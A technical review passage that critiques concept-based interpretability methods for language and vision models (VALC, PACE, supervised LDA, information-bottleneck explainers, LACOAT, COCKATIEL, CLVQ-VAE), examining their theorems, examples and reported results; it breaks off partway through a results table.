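People supplied the link between "air" and the agriculture label, but Wang and colleagues also argue formally that VALC's concepts explain predictions. They define what a conceptual interpretation should be, prove a theorem about it, and conclude that VALC finds the optimal concepts for interpreting a model's predictions. The definition and the theorem refer to the embeddings but not to the label.

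### The four properties

A conceptual interpretation, on their definition, has four properties:

1. Multi-level structure. Each concept has a Gaussian for the whole dataset, each document has a vector $\theta$ and each word has a vector $\phi_j$.
2. Normalisation. The entries of $\theta$ add up to one, and so do those of each $\phi_j$.
3. Additivity. One can add a concept to an embedding or subtract it, replacing $e_j$ with $e_j \pm x_k\mu_k$ for some weight $x_k$.
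4. Mutual information maximisation. The document-level and word-level concepts have the greatest possible mutual information with the embeddings.

The first three describe the format of the output. Any topic model with Gaussian topics and soft assignments has the first two, and one can add or subtract the centre of any cluster. VALC computes the weight $x_k$ by solving a separate least-squares problem for the mixture of centres nearest to the embedding, instead of taking it from $\theta$ or $\phi$. A concept's weight in an edit can therefore differ from its share in the explanation.

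Only the fourth property concerns the quality of the concepts. Mutual information is the average of $\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)p(b)}$. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. It is an odd ideal for an explanation on its own, because a "concept" that copied the embedding would score higher than any summary of it. VALC avoids this by limiting the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, the concept index of one word can carry at most 6.6 bits.

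Wang and colleagues say that VALC has all four properties and that SHAP, LIME, BERTopic and CETopic lack the fourth. They use a theorem to support the claim that VALC has the fourth property. For the other methods, they argue that word scores and multi-step pipelines tend to lose information. They do not measure the mutual information of any method.

### The theorem and its proof

Write $\beta$ for all the hidden variables of a document, meaning $\theta$ and the concept index of every word. Theorem 4.1 of the VALC paper gives an upper limit on the ELBO, $\mathcal{L}$:

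$$\mathcal{L} \le I(e;\beta) - H(e)$$

Here $I(e;\beta)$ is the mutual information between the document's embeddings and its concepts, and $H(e)$ is the entropy of the embeddings, the average of $-\log p(e)$. The entropy is constant if the backbone is fixed. Mutual information is a property of a whole distribution, so the theorem applies to the ELBO averaged over documents.

The proof begins with a joint distribution $s(e,\beta) = p(e)\,q(\beta \mid e)$. To sample from it, draw a document's embeddings from the data and then draw concepts from VALC's approximate posterior. The proof splits the ELBO into a likelihood term, the average of $\log p(e\mid\beta)$, and a remainder. It assumes that the remainder is never positive and drops it. It then splits the likelihood term into three parts:

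$$\log p(e\mid\beta) = \log\frac{s(e\mid\beta)}{p(e)} + \log p(e) + \log\frac{p(e\mid\beta)}{s(e\mid\beta)}$$

Averaged over $s$, the first part is $I(e;\beta)$, the second is $-H(e)$, and the third is minus a KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so removing the third part cannot lower the total, which proves the theorem.

The assumption about the remainder is wrong as printed. The proof writes the remainder as the average of $\log q(\beta)$, which can be positive because $\theta$ is continuous and its density, unlike a probability, can exceed one. With 100 concepts, a Dirichlet distribution that treats all proportions as equally likely has a density of $99!$, whose logarithm is about 359. The remainder in the actual ELBO is the average of $\log p(\beta) - \log q(\beta)$. This is minus the KL divergence from $q(\beta)$ to the prior, so it is never positive. An appendix to the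 VALC paper describes these terms this way. With this correction, the theorem holds for ordinary densities.

### What the bound guarantees

Wang and colleagues infer from the theorem that maximising the ELBO is equivalent to maximising the mutual information, but an inequality doesn't establish equivalence. At best, it shows that the mutual information is at least $\mathcal{L} + H(e)$. Raising the ELBO raises this lower bound, but the mutual information itself could still increase or decrease above it.

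In this case the lower bound on mutual information, $\mathcal{L} + H(e)$, is never above zero. The ELBO $\mathcal{L}$ cannot exceed the log evidence, and no model's average log evidence can exceed that of the true distribution, which is $-H(e)$. Since mutual information is never negative, the bound holds for every set of concepts, including useless ones.

The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. For example, suppose an "embedding" is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two equally common concepts. The table compares three models, using natural logarithms.

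| What the concepts generate | How $q$ assigns concepts | ELBO | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each generates 0 and 1 equally often | Evenly, whatever the embedding | −0.693 | 0 |
| One always generates 0, the other always 1 | To the matching concept | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| Each generates its own value 90% of the time | To the matching concept | −0.799 | 0.693 |

The first two models have the same ELBO, but the first model's concepts carry no information about the embedding, while the second model's concepts identify it exactly. Going from the third model to the first raises the ELBO and reduces the mutual information to zero.

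The cause is the KL penalty that the proof drops. Averaged over documents, this penalty is at least $I(e;\beta)$, so the ELBO subtracts at least as much as the information the concepts carry. The likelihood term alone gives a useful lower bound, but VALC maximises the whole ELBO. The middle of the proof shows that the average of the likelihood term plus $H(e)$ is at most $I(e;\beta)$, and this sum can be well above zero. In the second model it equals 0.693, the full mutual information.

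VALC's concepts will probably be informative in practice, for a different reason. If the embeddings form separate clusters, a single Gaussian fits them badly, and the model needs several distinct concepts to reach a high likelihood. This depends on the shape of the data and on the choice of Gaussians, so one would have to check it on each dataset.

The claim of optimality is therefore narrow. In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues call the interpretations optimal by their own definition, which has three requirements on format and a fourth that the theorem does not guarantee. Even the weaker claim that VALC maximises its ELBO would need further argument, because alternating updates can stop at a local maximum.

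### Attention counts and the proof

The last step of the proof requires $p(e\mid\beta)$ to be a true density, with a total of one over all possible embeddings. Otherwise the "KL divergence" can be negative. VALC raises each word's Gaussian density to the power of its count $w$, which changes the total. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the area under the new curve is

$$Z = \frac{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{(1-w)/2}}{\sqrt{w}}$$

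With a variance of 1, the area is 0.36 for a count of 1.8 and 3.47 for a count of 0.3.

This can make the theorem false. Suppose there is one concept, each document is one word with a count of 0.3, and the embeddings come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. With only one concept, the mutual information and the KL penalty are both zero. The entropy is 1.419, so by the theorem the ELBO should be at most −1.419, but it is 0.3 times −1.419, or −0.426.

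Adding the average of $\log Z$ to the right-hand side restores the inequality. This correction depends on the concept's variance, which VALC learns, so it cannot be ignored during training as a constant could. It can also be very large: in 768 dimensions with unit variances, a single word with a count of 0.3 contributes 956. The problem disappears when every count is one, so the theorem is guaranteed only for the scheme that ignores attention.

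### The missing classifier head

These faults matter less than the fact that VALC's model leaves out the prediction. The model contains embeddings, counts and concepts, all of which come from the backbone. The classifier's weight matrix $W$ does not appear in the model, the updates or the bound. If two classifier heads share a frozen backbone, VALC must therefore give them the same concepts for the same text, even when the heads predict opposite labels.

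Suppose a backbone produces vectors of two numbers. The first is near 3 for politics and −3 for sport, and the second is near 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. The sentence "The senator's memoir is a delight" has a CLS embedding of (3, 1), and its words have similar vectors. A VALC model with two concepts would separate politics from sport, because those groups are 6 apart and the sentiment groups are only 2 apart. Suppose also that three different heads are attached to this backbone, each of which computes one score and picks a label by the score's sign.

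| Head's weights | Score | Label | VALC's concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | Politics | Politics |
| (0, 1) | 1 | Positive | Politics |
| (0, −1) | −1 | Negative | Politics |

The concept is a fair explanation of the first label. The second and third labels contradict each other but have the same explanation, which is irrelevant to both. A model with four concepts might find a group for positive texts about politics, but it would still report that group for all three heads.

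The same thing could happen in the VALC paper. One M10 text belongs to biology, but BERT labels it social science. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to their "economics" concept, reasoning that economics is related to social science. If someone retrained the head on the same backbone and the model then chose biology, VALC would still report the economics concept.

The gap is easiest to see in tasks where the label depends on how two sentences relate. In one example from a paraphrase dataset, the VALC paper uses the concept of politics to interpret the model's correct prediction that one sentence paraphrases the other. But two sentences about politics may not be paraphrases. In a dataset of sentence pairs scored from 0 to 5 for similarity, the paper interprets a prediction of 0.118 with household life and tools, and a prediction of 4.672 with national security. These concepts describe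 what the sentences are about but don't explain why one pair scores low and the other high.

An appendix claims that maximising mutual information ensures that the concepts correlate strongly with both the model's representation and its predictions. Its example is the mutual information between the data analysis concept and the computer science label, but Theorem 4.1 doesn't include mutual information between concepts and labels.

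### Labels in fine-tuned embeddings

A defender of VALC could answer that nobody swaps heads in practice. Fine-tuning trains the backbone along with the head, so the embeddings contain information about the label, and concepts fitted to them should reflect it. In the example above, fine-tuning on sentiment might increase the distance between the positive and negative groups from 2 to 10, and two Gaussians would then separate the texts by sentiment.

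This is a reasonable defence for some fine-tuned models, but it does not apply to the main accuracy comparison in the VALC paper, which used a frozen backbone. It is also weaker for words than for whole texts. The final-layer vectors of the other words do not reach the head, so they change during fine-tuning only because the same weights compute the vectors at every position. How much they come to reflect the label has to be measured and may differ between models.

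A concept can contain information about the label without explaining it. If fine-tuning collapsed each class into one tight cluster, the concepts would match the classes, and VALC's explanation for a "positive" label would be that the text belongs to the positive group. A useful concept has to be more specific than the label and still affect it. Fine-tuned embeddings also keep distinctions that the head does not use, and VALC cannot separate these from the ones the head does use. One could fine-tune the same backbone on two tasks with the same texts and see whether the concepts change with the task, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

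### Supervised topic models

Topic modelling already had a way to include a label. *A framework for streamlined statistical prediction using topic models* (2019) points out that LDA infers topics without using the outcome one wants to predict.

Blei and McAuliffe addressed this in 2007 with supervised LDA, which adds a response variable to each document. *Supervised Topic Models* (2010) describes the method. The model generates a document's words as LDA does, with a topic $z_n$ for each word. It then draws the response $y$ from a generalised linear model, such as linear or logistic regression, whose input is $\bar z$, the share of the document's words that came from each topic.

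Suppose six of a review's ten words come from a praise topic and four from a plot topic, so that $\bar z = (0.6, 0.4)$. If the coefficients for "positive" are (2, 0) and those for "negative" are (0, 0), the scores are 1.2 and 0, and the probability of "positive" is 0.77. The coefficients show which label each topic makes more likely, and VALC has no equivalent to them.

The method learns the topics and the coefficients together, so it tends to find topics that help predict the response. It uses $\bar z$ rather than the document's underlying proportions $\theta$ so that the response depends on the document's actual contents and on topics with a consistent meaning, as *The supervised hierarchical Dirichlet process* (2014) explains. The model in that paper also doesn't require the number of topics to be fixed in advance.

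Class labels are harder to handle than numerical responses. *MedLDA* (2009) traces the difficulty to the normalising factor in the label's distribution (for a softmax, the sum over all classes), whose average under $q$ has no simple formula. The words can also outweigh the label, since a document of 120 words contributes 120 word terms to the likelihood and only one label term. DiscLDA, another variant that *MedLDA* describes, instead maximises the probability of the labels given the documents.

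In these models, $y$ is the true label or another real-world outcome. To explain a classifier, one would replace $y$ with the classifier's prediction.

### PACE

Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, included the prediction in a concept model for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as BERT processes words. All three also co-wrote the VALC paper, and their method, PACE, keeps most of VALC's structure. Patch embeddings replace word embeddings, and the CLS token's attention again supplies virtual counts. PACE adds two variables. One is the transformer's predicted label $\hat y$, drawn from a softmax regression on $\bar z$ as in supervised LDA. The other indicates whether two images are versions of the same original, which encourages similar concepts for an image and a slightly altered copy.

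The ELBO accordingly has a term for the embeddings, a term for the prediction and a term for stability. In the update for a patch's concept probabilities, the prediction adds this amount to the exponent for concept $k$:

$$\frac{1}{J}\Big(\eta_{\hat y k} - \sum_n p_n\eta_{nk}\Big)$$

Here $J$ is the number of patches, $\eta_{nk}$ is the coefficient of concept $k$ for class $n$, and $p_n$ is the regression's current probability for that class. The update favours concepts that support the transformer's label more than they support the classes to which the regression currently gives high probability. This effect shrinks to zero as the regression's probability for the transformer's label approaches one.

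It is hard to tell from the paper how much this matters, because its generative process draws patch $j$'s embedding $Ja_j$ times, where $a_j$ is the patch's attention weight, but the printed updates use $a_j$ alone. With 197 patches, the two counts differ by a factor of 197. For a patch with average attention and two concepts whose squared distances from it differ by 31, a count of $Ja_j$ means the embedding changes the log odds between the concepts by about 15. The label would then need a difference in coefficients of about 3,000 to match it. If the count is $a_j$, a difference in coefficients of about 15 is enough.

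PACE partly addresses the problem of the two heads, since a head for topic and a head for sentiment could now lead to different concepts. But if two heads differ only in having their labels swapped, PACE can fit both with the same concepts and swapped coefficients. Only the coefficients then show which label a concept supports. The paper defines PACE's explanation as the Gaussians, $\theta$ and $\phi$, which leaves the coefficients out, so a user would need to see them too.

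The paper judges explanations by five desiderata. Faithfulness is the accuracy with which a logistic regression on $\theta$ recovers the transformer's predictions on test images. Stability is the relative change in $\theta$ when someone alters the image, with lower values better. Sparsity is the share of concepts with a value near zero. Multi-level structure means that there are explanations for the dataset, the image and the patch, and parsimony means a small total number of concepts. Wang and colleagues tested PACE on a synthetic dataset of coloured images and on photographs of flowers, cars and birds, and report these averages:

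| Method | Faithfulness | Stability (lower is better) | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Saliency maps | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| AGI, a gradient method | 0.59 | 1.74 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | 0.44 | 2.02 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| CRAFT, a concept method | 0.15 | 1.85 | 0.23 |

PACE's lead in faithfulness varies by dataset. It scored 0.80 on flowers and 0.56 on birds, where the next best scores were 0.57 and 0.49. On cars it tied with saliency maps at 0.50, and on the synthetic images three methods scored 1.00. A score of 0.50 is far above chance with 196 types of car, but it also means the regression could not recover the transformer's label for half the test images. CRAFT's scores of 0.01 or less on the three photographic datasets may have a technical cause. The PACE paper notes that CRAFT requires separate training for each class. If so, concept 7 for one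 class need not correspond to concept 7 for another, and a single regression over all classes would fail.

The faithfulness score is partly circular. When PACE explains a test image, it takes the transformer's predicted label as an input, and the regression then tries to recover that label from the concepts PACE inferred. The leak may be slight, given the size of the label's contribution, discussed above, but the reported results do not include a run that withholds the label from test images.

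PACE also has a mutual-information theorem, with a term for the information between the prediction and the concepts. The proof is weak for this term because it reduces the label term to 1 and then uses the fact that 1 is at most the mutual information plus some constant, which is true of any concepts. It also assumes that every coefficient lies between −1 and 1. Under that assumption, the regression could never give any of the 200 bird species a probability above 3.6%.

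A better lower bound on the mutual information between labels and concepts is the entropy of the transformer's labels plus the average log probability that the regression gives those labels. Unlike the bound for VALC, it can be well above zero. With 200 equally common labels, the entropy is 5.3 nats, so an average log probability of −1 would guarantee at least 4.3 nats of mutual information out of a possible 5.3. Computing the bound with concepts inferred from the embeddings alone would avoid counting leaked information.

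A positive result would still not show that the transformer uses the concepts. For the black-footed albatross, PACE's top three concepts are ocean background, brown feathers and long wings. The ocean concept could predict the label because the transformer relies on the background, or only because albatrosses usually appear in front of the sea.

### Information-bottleneck explainers

PACE still has to account for every patch embedding, including the parts that have no bearing on the label. The information bottleneck drops this requirement. It looks for an encoding $Z$ of the input $X$ that predicts an output $Y$ and otherwise retains as little of $X$ as possible, by maximising

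$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\,I(Z;X)$$

The number $\beta$, unrelated to VALC's hidden variables, sets the price of information about the input. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) made this practical for neural networks by replacing the two terms with quantities that one can estimate from samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(y\mid z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z))$$

The first term rewards predicting $y$ from $z$, and the second, the KL term, penalises moving away from a fixed distribution $r(z)$. The objective closely resembles the ELBO, with the likelihood of the output in place of the likelihood of the input. *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (2026) stresses that, unlike a variational autoencoder, which is trained on an ELBO, the bottleneck has no term for reconstructing the input and gets all its supervision from the task. *Weakly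 Supervised Bayesian Shape Modeling from Unsegmented Medical Images* (2024), which applies the method to anatomy, describes the KL term as encouraging $Z$ to compress $X$. VALC's ELBO contains the same kind of term, so maximising that ELBO is not the same as maximising information about the embeddings.

The earlier topic and sentiment example shows the difference. Suppose topic and sentiment are independent, each carries one bit, and the head uses only sentiment. With $\beta = 0.1$, the possible encodings compare as follows.

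| What $Z$ keeps | $I(Z;Y)$ | $I(Z;X)$ | Bottleneck objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and sentiment | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Sentiment | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Topic | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottleneck selects sentiment alone, or nothing if $\beta$ is above one. VALC's fourth property favors keeping both sentiment and topic, and scores the two equally.

VIBI (Bang et al., 2019) turns the bottleneck into a post-hoc explainer by using the black-box model's own output as $Y$. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes VIBI as having two trainable parts: an explainer that selects a few chunks of the input, such as words, and an approximator that is trained to reproduce the model's output from those chunks. The objective balances the selection's sufficiency against its brevity. An older method, L2X, has the same two parts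 but, according to *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (2022), only minimises the mismatch between the approximator and the model.

Including the prediction in the objective does not make the explanation faithful. The explainer sees the whole text, so its choice of words can reveal the label even if the words themselves do not. It could select a comma whenever the model predicts "positive" and a full stop whenever it predicts "negative", and the approximator would learn to infer the label from the punctuation mark. A penalty on length would not prevent this, because one selected token is enough to encode a label with two values. The approximator may also use the selected words differently from the original model.

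Results from outside the original group are modest. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) reran VIBI on IMDB film reviews with four combinations of settings and got faithfulness scores between 55.6% and 56.7%, so tuning made little difference.

*Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining* argues that imitating the black box may be unnecessary and replaces the model's output with the true label. This may well find useful features, but the aim is no longer to explain the model. When the model is wrong, the true label leads the explainer towards the evidence the model should have used.

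Other researchers applied the bottleneck during training. Paranjape and colleagues (2020) used it to control the conciseness of rationales, the excerpts of a text offered as the basis for a label. *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) trains masks to identify the words that matter for a task and reduce the irrelevant information that reaches the classifier. It tests them with three kinds of network, including BERT, on seven datasets and reports gains in both accuracy and interpretability. A gain in accuracy means the classifier's predictions changed, so the masks explain the new classifier and not the one without them.

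More recent work uses the bottleneck for other purposes, such as detecting and reducing hallucinations in vision-language models, which *VIB-Probe* (2026) does by applying it to their internal representations. The text explainers above select words, so, like word scores, they don't show whether a selected "trump" is a verb or a surname. A bottleneck over VALC's concept vectors, with the model's prediction as $Y$, would combine the two approaches.

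### Changing the model instead

In a concept bottleneck model, the head uses the concepts because it has no other input. In the example with three heads, each would have visible weights on "politics" and "positive", and the two opposite sentiment heads would have opposite weights. This approach requires retraining, so it can't explain a classifier already in use, since the retrained model may reach different decisions or reach the same ones for other reasons. Someone who is free to choose the model can decide whether a direct link between concepts and label is worth the retraining. The concept names would still need checking, because an activation called "politics" may respond to something else.

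## Tracing one prediction to clusters and discrete codes

LACOAT, the clustering method of Yu and colleagues, uses integrated-gradients scores to pick out important words, then matches those words to clusters. A language model then describes what each cluster and the text have in common. Unlike PACE, LACOAT has no statistical model of the label, so only the integrated-gradients scores connect its clusters to the prediction.

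### Clustering the training words

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, devised the clustering step. It starts with every embedding as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters into one. Ward's criterion picks the merger that adds the least to the total squared distance between embeddings and their cluster centres. For clusters of $n_a$ and $n_b$ embeddings with centres $c_a$ and $c_b$, a merger adds

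$$\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a+n_b}\,\lVert c_a-c_b\rVert^2$$

With one-dimensional embeddings at 0, 1, 4 and 6, the first merger joins 0 and 1, which increases the total squared distance from the points to their cluster means by 0.5. The second joins 4 and 6 and adds 2. Joining the two pairs would add 20.25. An analyst who wants two clusters stops before that merger. The record of mergers forms a tree, and cutting it at different heights gives different numbers of clusters.

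Dalvi and colleagues applied this to about 210,000 word occurrences from news text and cut the tree into 1,000 clusters. Annotators examined 279 clusters from BERT's last layer and judged 87.1% of them meaningful, under a generous definition that counted any shared property as a concept, including a common prefix. Two neighbouring clusters contained decimal numbers, one for percentages and the other for sums of money. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "aunt", although the sentences did not indicate anyone's sex. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, so a study limited to standard grammatical categories would have missed most of them.

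The procedure needs a lot of memory because it compares every pair of embeddings. Dalvi and colleagues say 200,000 vectors need about 400 gigabytes. Memory grows with the square of the number of vectors, so a million would need about 10 terabytes. Yu and colleagues therefore drop words that occur fewer than five times and sample up to 20 occurrences of each remaining word, assuming that a word has at most 20 facets. They keep every CLS embedding. They use 400 clusters for sentiment and for inference between sentences, and 600 for part-of-speech tagging and toxicity. With fewer than 1,000 training texts, the clusters were too sparse to form clear concepts.

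K-means clustering needs less computation, but Yu and colleagues caution that it assumes round clusters. Ward's criterion minimises the same total squared distance, so it also favours compact groups, though its early merges are permanent and can leave irregular borders.

### One negative review, layer by layer

Yu and colleagues follow a negative film review through a RoBERTa model (a retrained variant of BERT) that they fine-tuned on sentiment. They run LACOAT separately at each layer, counting the input embeddings as layer 0.

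Integrated gradients gives every token a score, using an all-zero baseline and 500 steps. LACOAT selects tokens from the highest score down until they account for at least half of the total. If four tokens had scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it would select the first two. A logistic regression trained to predict the cluster of each training embedding then assigns each selected token to a cluster. Dalvi and colleagues had tried choosing the nearest cluster centre, but this was inaccurate because the clusters were irregularly shaped.

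At layer 0, the most important token in the review is a negative word, and its cluster contains both positive and negative comparative and superlative adjectives, so the cluster captures the word's grammar but not its sentiment. At layer 6, the most important token falls in a cluster of negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the most important token is CLS, and its cluster consists of the CLS embeddings of training sentences. LACOAT shows five of these sentences, chosen at random. ChatGPT then receives the review and the cluster, but not the predicted label, and briefly describes what they share.

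Yu and colleagues consider the last layer's clusters the most informative and concentrate on them. But the model's head takes only the final CLS embedding, so no other token can receive attribution at that layer. The explanation is then a group of similar training sentences, which does not address the several uses of "trump", the problem that motivated the method.

The problem of the three heads also recurs in the last layer, because LACOAT maps their shared CLS embedding to the same cluster whatever label each head predicts. In lower layers, attributions can differ between heads, so LACOAT can select different words for each one, but the set of clusters is the same.

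### How well the steps work

No one knows the correct clusters, so Yu and colleagues checked each step indirectly. They counted a cluster as single-class if more than 90% of its tokens came from sentences with the same label. To test the mapping, they trained the logistic regression on 90% of the clustered embeddings and measured how often it assigned the other 10% to their original clusters. The table gives the last-layer results for sentiment. XLM-R is a multilingual version of RoBERTa. Llama-2-chat is a generative model, which they did not fine-tune, and they used the last token of the prompt in place of CLS.

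| Model | Single-class clusters | Correct cluster ranked first | Correct cluster in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78% | 68.24% | 94.24% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 70.83% | 95.67% |
| XLM-R | 94% | 55.30% | 91.74% |
| Llama-2-chat | 67% | 66.47% | 94.88% |

For part-of-speech tags, BERT's mapping was right 84.19% of the time on the first choice and 99.05% of the time within the top five. Yu and colleagues also tested the attribution step by checking whether the most important token lay in a cluster whose class matched the prediction. In the last layer, it did more than 99% of the time for the three fine-tuned sentiment models and 71% of the time for Llama-2-chat.

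A high share of single-class clusters is weak evidence that the clusters are good explanations. Fine-tuning pushes the two classes apart, and almost any way of dividing two well-separated groups into 400 clusters gives single-class clusters. In an extreme case, layer 0 of Llama-2-chat, 399 of the 400 clusters are single-class and the mapping is 97.55% accurate, yet the clusters are probably useless. If every prompt ends in the same token, that token's layer-0 vector is the same for every review. The figures are consistent with one giant cluster and 399 clusters of one sentence each, since always choosing the giant cluster would be right for 97.1% of the 13,878 training sentences.

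The opposite failure occurred on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT's last layer had no single-class clusters. Yu and colleagues suggest that BERT may not capture the task, but their BERT classified 84% of the test pairs correctly, so its CLS embeddings must distinguish the classes in a way the clusters did not reflect. Squared distance gives most weight to the directions in which embeddings vary most, and the classification head may use other directions.

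### Why mapping gets worse in late layers

The mapping is almost perfect at layer 0 and deteriorates higher up. RoBERTa's sentiment results show when this happens.

| Layer | Single-class clusters | Correct cluster ranked first | Correct cluster in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 99.95% | 100% |
| 7 | 15% | 96.13% | 99.63% |
| 8 | 35% | 87.42% | 98.43% |
| 9 | 88% | 75.38% | 96.07% |
| 10 | 94% | 65.84% | 93.46% |
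| 12 | 95% | 70.83% | 95.67% |

At layer 0, a vector depends mostly on the word itself, so the regression can predict the cluster largely by identifying the word. Yu and colleagues attribute the later decline to embeddings in upper layers, which tend to point in similar directions and so leave the clusters close together. The top-five figures support this explanation, because the correct cluster is usually among the regression's five highest-ranked predictions.

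In the table, accuracy falls most between layers 7 and 10, where the embeddings separate by class. This separation may be a more specific cause of the drop. Once most embeddings lie in two groups, the 400 clusters have to divide those groups finely, and the borders between neighbouring clusters may be close to arbitrary. In Llama-2-chat, by contrast, accuracy on the first choice is lowest at layer 4, at 19.90%, and then rises.

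A first-choice accuracy of 68% means that nearly a third of the embeddings go to a different cluster from the one the clustering assigned. A neighbouring cluster may well have the same sentiment but contain different sentences. This matters to users because the cluster's content is all that LACOAT provides beyond a word score.

### Hard clusters and graded posteriors

LACOAT's clusters resemble a simplified version of VALC's Gaussian concepts, without separate covariances, attention counts or document proportions. If every concept in a Gaussian mixture had the same round shape, all concepts were equally common, and each word had to belong to exactly one, maximising the likelihood of the embeddings would mean minimising their total squared distance to the centres. Clustering with Ward's criterion approximates this minimisation one merger at a time.

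Compared with VALC, LACOAT mainly loses the posterior over concepts. For an embedding halfway between two equally common and similarly shaped concepts, VALC reports about 50% for each, while LACOAT reports a single cluster. LACOAT's regression computes a probability for every cluster, and reporting the top five with their probabilities would show how uncertain the choice was. Dalvi and colleagues used these probabilities to build a larger dataset, accepting a new word only if the regression assigned it to a cluster with at least 97% probability. But these probabilities measure uncertainty about which cluster the clustering procedure would have chosen, not about a latent variable in a model of the data.

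VALC's advantage may also be small in practice. In 768 dimensions, its posteriors are probably close to zero or one, so it could assign a word too confidently to one of two similar concepts. LACOAT's tree at least shows when two clusters are neighbours.

### Concepts by matrix factorisation

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) instead lets a text contain several concepts in different amounts. The method collects excerpts that the classifier assigns to one class, puts their activations from a hidden layer of the classifier head into a matrix $A$, and approximates $A$ by $UW^{\top}$, where $U$ and $W$ have no negative entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one excerpt. To rank the concepts, the method randomly varies these amounts, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the head. Each concept's total Sobol index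 is the share of the variation in the output that involves that concept, alone or in combination with others. Removing words or clauses and recomputing the amounts shows which parts of a text express each concept.

This ranking does use the head, so two heads could give the same concepts different importance. On IMDB film reviews, removing concepts in order of their score changed RoBERTa's output faster than removing them in random order. On beer reviews, the best-matching concepts overlapped with passages that people had marked for appearance, aroma, palate and taste. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47.0, against 40.9 for the best competing method. Jourdan and colleagues chose those concepts by their scores on the same annotated reviews, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. The method also needs a layer without negative values, which Jourdan and colleagues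 added to RoBERTa's head before fine-tuning. An existing classifier without such a layer would need changing first.

### Discrete codes that span two layers

LACOAT clusters each layer separately, so it can produce the same concept several times. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received, so information present at layer 8 largely persists at layer 12. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to merge these duplicates with a method called CLVQ-VAE, described in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*. Yu and Sajjad worked on both methods.

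CLVQ-VAE adapts the vector-quantised variational autoencoder, which is common in image processing. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code. Vector quantisation restricts the code to a fixed list of learned vectors, called a codebook. In CLVQ-VAE, the codebook has 400 vectors, and each is a concept. CLVQ-VAE tries to reconstruct a higher layer's embeddings from those of a lower layer, in three steps.

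1. The encoder changes the lower-layer embedding $x$ slightly, to $z = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wx+b)$. LN is a rescaling step, and training sets the mixing weight $\alpha$, which cannot exceed 0.5.
2. The quantiser replaces $z$ with a nearby vector from the codebook.
3. The decoder, a small transformer with six layers, predicts the higher-layer embeddings from the codes of the whole text. It can also consult the unquantised vectors $z$.

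The loss is the squared error of the prediction plus 0.1 times the squared distance between $z$ and its code. The second term, the commitment loss, keeps the encoder's output near the codebook.

During training, the quantiser samples one of the five nearest codes, with probability proportional to $e^{-d_j}$ at the temperature used, where $d_j$ is the squared distance to code $j$. With squared distances of 10, 11, 12, 14 and 20, the probabilities are about 66%, 24%, 9%, 1% and almost zero. Sampling is meant to keep more codes in use, but it had little effect. On film reviews with RoBERTa, the effective number of codes was 207 when the quantiser always took the nearest code and 211 when it sampled from five.

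The codes start at the centres of a k-means clustering and then follow a running average. If a batch assigns $n_j$ vectors with sum $s_j$ to code $j$, the updates are

$$N_j \leftarrow 0.99N_j + 0.01n_j,\qquad m_j \leftarrow 0.99m_j + 0.01s_j,\qquad e_j = \frac{m_j}{N_j}$$

For example, a one-dimensional code at 2 with $N_j = 10$ moves to 2.005 when a batch assigns it five vectors averaging 3. If the batch assigns it nothing, $m_j$ and $N_j$ shrink by the same factor and the code stays where it is, which VALC's minibatch update does not guarantee.

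These updates limit what the second layer can contribute. Each code is an average of encoder outputs, so the prediction error can influence the codes only through the encoder, which keeps at least half of the original embedding. The codebook should therefore stay fairly close to a k-means clustering of the lower layer. The decoder also has access to the unquantised vectors, so the codes do not have to contain all the information needed for the prediction. Garg and colleagues defend this access by showing that it made the codes more distinct in eight of nine settings.

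### Results of removing a code

Garg and colleagues tested CLVQ-VAE on film reviews, toxic comments and news articles in four categories. They applied it to layers 8 and 12 of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, layers 28 and 32 of Llama-2-7B, and layers 32 and 36 of Qwen2.5-3B. They compared it with LACOAT's clusters, a codebook that reconstructs its own layer, and single-layer and cross-layer sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

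The test of a method finds the token with the highest integrated-gradients score, looks up its concept, and removes the concept's direction from the text's lower-layer representation. It then measures the accuracy of a probe trained on the unmodified representations. The table gives the probe's accuracy on film reviews, where lower accuracy after removal counts as better.

| Representation | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
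|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.905 | 0.873 |
| Random direction removed | 0.819 | 0.824 | 0.904 | 0.875 |
| LACOAT cluster removed | 0.627 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.674 |
| Single-layer code removed | 0.063 | 0.762 | 0.803 | 0.614 |
| Single-layer SAE concept removed | 0.222 | 0.737 | 0.909 | 0.863 |
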